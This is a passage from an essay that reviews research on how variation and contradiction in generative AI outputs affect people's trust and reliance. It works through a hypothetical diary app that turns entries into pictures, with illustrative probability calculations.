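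Variety mostly helps in products. *POET* (2025) presents a tool that automatically expands prompts to make the pictures more diverse. Its users reached a result they liked in 0.85 fewer rounds on average and rated their satisfaction 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Users of the tool in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) were happier with the variety they got than when they could only edit the prompt. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who build software with language models had mixed feelings about variety. They often sampled five to ten outputs to "get a feel" for the range, but those who make complex products for other people saw randomness as a liability.

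When an image is meant to describe the user, its accuracy is harder to judge by looking, because a sunny harbour and a grey street may be equally well drawn. Variation between results matters most in these cases because it shows how much of the image was due to chance.

Variation says little about how a company looks after a diary. It has a small bearing on what the system has stored. A telling detail, such as the sign in Willison's dog picture, can show that the software had a fact, but several pictures without the detail are weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose a stored detail turns up in a share $q$ of pictures. The chance that it appears in none of $n$ pictures is

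$$(1-q)^n$$

If each picture had a 10% chance of including the detail (an invented value for $q$), four pictures would all leave it out 66% of the time, and even twenty would all leave it out 12% of the time.

People's opinion of the pictures may still affect how they treat the rest of the system. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separated several kinds of trust in a chatbot and found that only trust in its competence predicted whether people followed it. Someone who thinks an app illustrates her diary well may therefore accept what the pictures seem to show about her without having decided whether she trusts the company with the diary.

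### When answers contradict each other

Most experiments on varying results use text and begin with questions that have a correct answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those 13. Contradictions helped some people. One participant saw ChatGPT change the debut date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, checked individual facts over three more rounds, and got the question right. But seeing the same answer several times made some people more confident.

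The researchers then gave 308 adults in the United States eight hard questions with two possible answers each. An invented AI system called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. The participants did not learn during the experiment which answers were right. Three of the 12 explanations the researchers had prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

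When Theta gave a wrong answer, 83.3% of responses agreed with it if the explanation was consistent, compared with 69.7% if the explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions reduced agreement, but most responses still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. ChatGPT had produced the contradictions by itself, so the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the others in other ways too. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers.

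An earlier experiment suggests that they do. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three AI-written passages, and answered again. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Adding up the researchers' counts shows how many people who had started with a different answer switched to the AI's, or to the majority's if three passages disagreed:

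| What they read | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 switched | 18 of 19 switched |
| Three passages, two against one | 27 of 38 switched | 11 of 16 switched |

Conflicting passages from the AI made people keep their first answer more often, by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong. The conflict was a sign to be careful, but it didn't show which passage to doubt. Some people chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, and one participant felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages." People who saw conflicting passages also rated the AI as less capable. Two conflicting passages improved their understanding of the text, but three did not.

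In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a system's answers express doubt. They gave eight medical questions to 404 people, most of whom saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". These people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

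The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no clue to which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by making people think again or look elsewhere, since participants could use any source they liked. Someone wondering what a picture reveals about her has fewer sources to check.

### Agreement is a weak sign too

People can put too much weight on consistency. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed each of 19 people, mostly graduate students, one answer from GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. One participant who got the same main answer ten times concluded that the model might be using a reliable source.

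Their logic puzzle shows why this is risky. Of three unrelated girls, Olive has a sister, and Keira and Clarissa each have a brother. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but in a set of ten answers the researchers printed, eight began by naming Keira. If the most common of $n$ conflicting answers appears $m$ times, at least $n-m$ of them must be wrong. Here the formula gives a minimum of two wrong answers, but eight were wrong.

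People can learn to rely less on an unreliable system if they find out the right answer afterwards. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade people. Among people who received no feedback, the models still changed the minds of 89% of those with low confidence in their own answer and 44% of those with high confidence on the last trial. The figure fell to 21%, which was not significantly above chance, only when people were very confident and feedback had shown the model to be consistently unhelpful. A diary app gives no such feedback, because nobody tells the user whether a picture was right about her.

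People can also trust a system less without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links a chatbot's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the chatbot less with the tool than with an ordinary interface, but there was no significant difference in how much they relied on it. So people who say they trust an image generator less after seeing its results vary may still be drawing conclusions about themselves from its pictures.

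Swoopes and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between seeing one answer and seeing ten, though 19 people are too few to rule out a difference. In interviews, people given the logic puzzle mostly took varying answers as a bad sign, and one said that a bunch of different answers showed the system had "no idea what it's talking about". But someone whose question was who invented the light bulb thought the variety showed that the system was knowledgeable.

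Four participants asked for advice on work-life balance, which has no single correct answer. One disliked the conflicting suggestions. Another trusted the system more with ten answers, because "I can always find some information that I really approve of." If people respond to pictures of their day as the second participant did, variation could increase their trust.

### Being told how you feel

The closest evidence on how people respond to what a system tells them about themselves comes from research on body sensors. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, begins with a survey of 188 people. They were strongly interested in automatic tracking of stress and emotion, and many expected such systems to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

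The researchers then ran an experiment with 64 people using electrodermal activity, the small changes in how well skin conducts electricity as a person sweats. They presented the data as showing that the person was "alert and engaged", as showing that the person was "stressed", or with no interpretation. The labels significantly influenced the emotions that people reported. Participants described ways to test the system but deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged access to their emotions.

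Skin conductance rises with both excitement and stress, so either label could fit the same reading. A picture of a day can also be read in more than one way, which makes this experiment the best guide to how one gloomy picture might affect a user. But a label such as "stressed" names a feeling, while a picture of a grey street leaves the user to decide what it means. A sensor also measures something the wearer can't easily observe, so deferring to it is partly reasonable, whereas an app that works from a diary entry has only what its user wrote.

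A useful follow-up would show each person both labels for the same reading. If each label then influenced people less, that would be evidence that seeing results vary makes them less likely to accept a statement about themselves too readily.

A study of chatbots suggests that a steady tone may increase trust. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) followed 24 people who often used chatbots for emotional support, through two weeks of diaries and an interview. Familiarity from personalisation was one source of trust. The chatbots' uniformly personalised, positive and persuasive language appeared to encourage trust and to discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine. The researchers did not vary the language, so they can't say what effect a less even tone would have had. An app whose pictures of the same day range from bleak to cheerful would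 at least remind the user more often that a machine made them.

### Why two pictures rarely contradict each other

A reader who sees both "the United Kingdom" and "Germany" as answers to the Nobel question knows that at least one is wrong. But a grey street and a sunny harbour can both fit the same user, who may have felt low at lunch and content by evening, or may read the harbour as what she was hoping for. However much the pictures vary, they could all be right.

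Pictures can contradict each other when they are meant to show the same original, but pictures generated from a diary entry have no original. If software restores a damaged photograph in two ways, and a face has a scar in only one of them, one restoration must be wrong. *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration* (2023) therefore recommends showing users the range of possible restorations, particularly in medical and scientific imaging.

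Variation may work better as a warning if it is described in words. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) studied 15 blind or partially sighted people, who often use AI to describe images that they can't check. For each of nine images, participants got a single description, a list of nine descriptions from three AI models, or a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. They then looked for unreliable statements.

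| What participants got | Unreliable statements found per image | Rated reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| A summary of the nine | 2.62 | 3.93 |

The effect held for matters of taste, such as whether a room's decoration is cohesive. Across the images that called for such judgements, participants flagged 5 statements with a single description, 28 with the list and 29 with the summary. The researchers had asked participants to look for unreliable statements, including opinions, so they were much more alert than someone enjoying a picture of her day. They also wrongly flagged 17 sound statements with the list, compared with 5 with a single description.

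The woman with the diary app could apply the same idea by writing down what she thinks each picture shows about her day before she presses "regenerate". If she wrote "I was lonely" under the street and "I was at peace" under the harbour, she could compare the two sentences with each other and with her memory.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies how much an image generator's pictures differ and measures whether people trust or rely on them less. Studies of tools that diversify pictures report on satisfaction. *Is Your Prompt Detailed Enough?* (2024) measured 132 people's trust in an image generator, but it varied whether the tool coached people on their prompts, not how much the pictures differed.

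### One gloomy picture or four moods

Suppose two women, Mina and Ruth, write the same diary entry, "Long day. Finished the report and walked home." Mina's app makes one picture, of an empty grey street in the rain. Ruth's app works the same way but shows her four pictures: the same grey street, a sunny harbour, a crowded market and a snowy field with one lit window.

Mina has seen very little of what the app could have made. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) estimates that DALL-E 3, the generator in the KAIST app, can run one prompt with 100 to 200 random seeds before new pictures add little variety. She can conclude that the app is able to draw this entry as a gloomy scene, but she can't tell whether it usually would.

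Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app draws a gloomy scene for 60% of pictures made from sad entries and 30% of pictures made from all other entries. Mina's single picture doubles the odds that her entry reads as sad. If those odds were even to start with, the probability rises from 50% to 67%. Ruth has one gloomy picture and three that are not, so her odds change by a factor of

$$\frac{0.6\times0.4^3}{0.3\times0.7^3}\approx0.37$$

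and the probability falls from 50% to 27%. The same grey street points towards sadness when it is the only picture and is part of the evidence against it when three brighter ones come with it.

But these figures describe how the app interprets the entry. Both women know how the day felt, while the app has only the ten or so words they typed. Neither has learned anything about her feelings unless a picture reminded her of something. Mina is more likely to think she has, because a single gloomy picture looks like a verdict. She is much like someone whose sensor display shows "stressed".

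Ruth is safer from that mistake but more exposed to another. Suppose that any one picture has a 40% chance of feeling right to its user. The chance that at least one of Ruth's four feels right is

$$1-0.6^4\approx0.87$$

so she is more than twice as likely as Mina to find a picture that seems to capture her day. If she settles on the snowy field and gives the app credit for understanding her, the variety will have raised her trust, although she did the choosing. She might also accept all four as one account of a day that had a bit of everything in it, and then no set of pictures could have seemed wrong.

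Seeing four pictures may therefore make Ruth less likely to believe something false about her mood while making her think more highly of the app. An experiment would have to measure these effects separately. Researchers could collect an entry and a mood rating from each person, show half of them one picture and the other half four, and then ask everyone to rate their mood that day again and say how well the app understands them. Giving some people four pictures made from a stranger's entry would show how much of the feeling of being understood comes from simply having a choice.

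### What appropriate reliance would mean here

Appropriate reliance usually means relying on a system where it is right and not where it is wrong. That definition suits the Nobel question, but a picture of a day is rarely right or wrong. When a person treats a picture as a statement about herself, a workable substitute is that her conclusions shouldn't depend on which picture she happened to get. The exception is when the picture reminds her of something she can confirm from her own memory or records.

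Mina is relying on the picture of the grey street appropriately if it prompts her to ask whether she was low today, and she then remembers eating lunch alone and minding it. The picture of the harbour might not have prompted her to ask, but her answer is based on her memory of the lunch. If she instead decides she must have been low because the street is grey, she is relying on the picture inappropriately, since the harbour would have led her to the opposite conclusion.

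Ruth can learn a little more by looking at what her four pictures have in common. If a road appears in all of them, it may have come from the walk home in her entry, or the app may put roads in most of its pictures. She would need pictures from other entries to tell, as with the measure of the data's share. Either way, she would learn more about the app's use of her words from the road than from the mood of any one picture.

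Chance doesn't matter when an image is used as a product. Ruth can hang the harbour on her wall because she likes it, even though another seed would have given her a forest. But people can rely on a product more than they realise. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), designers' sketches tended to share more features with an example they had seen when the AI images they had just viewed also had those features. One participant described the approach as "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak".

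Whether to keep giving the app a diary is a separate decision that should depend on what the company stores, who can read it and whether it trains models on it. Mina and Ruth have the same reasons for and against sharing it, even though their pictures were different.
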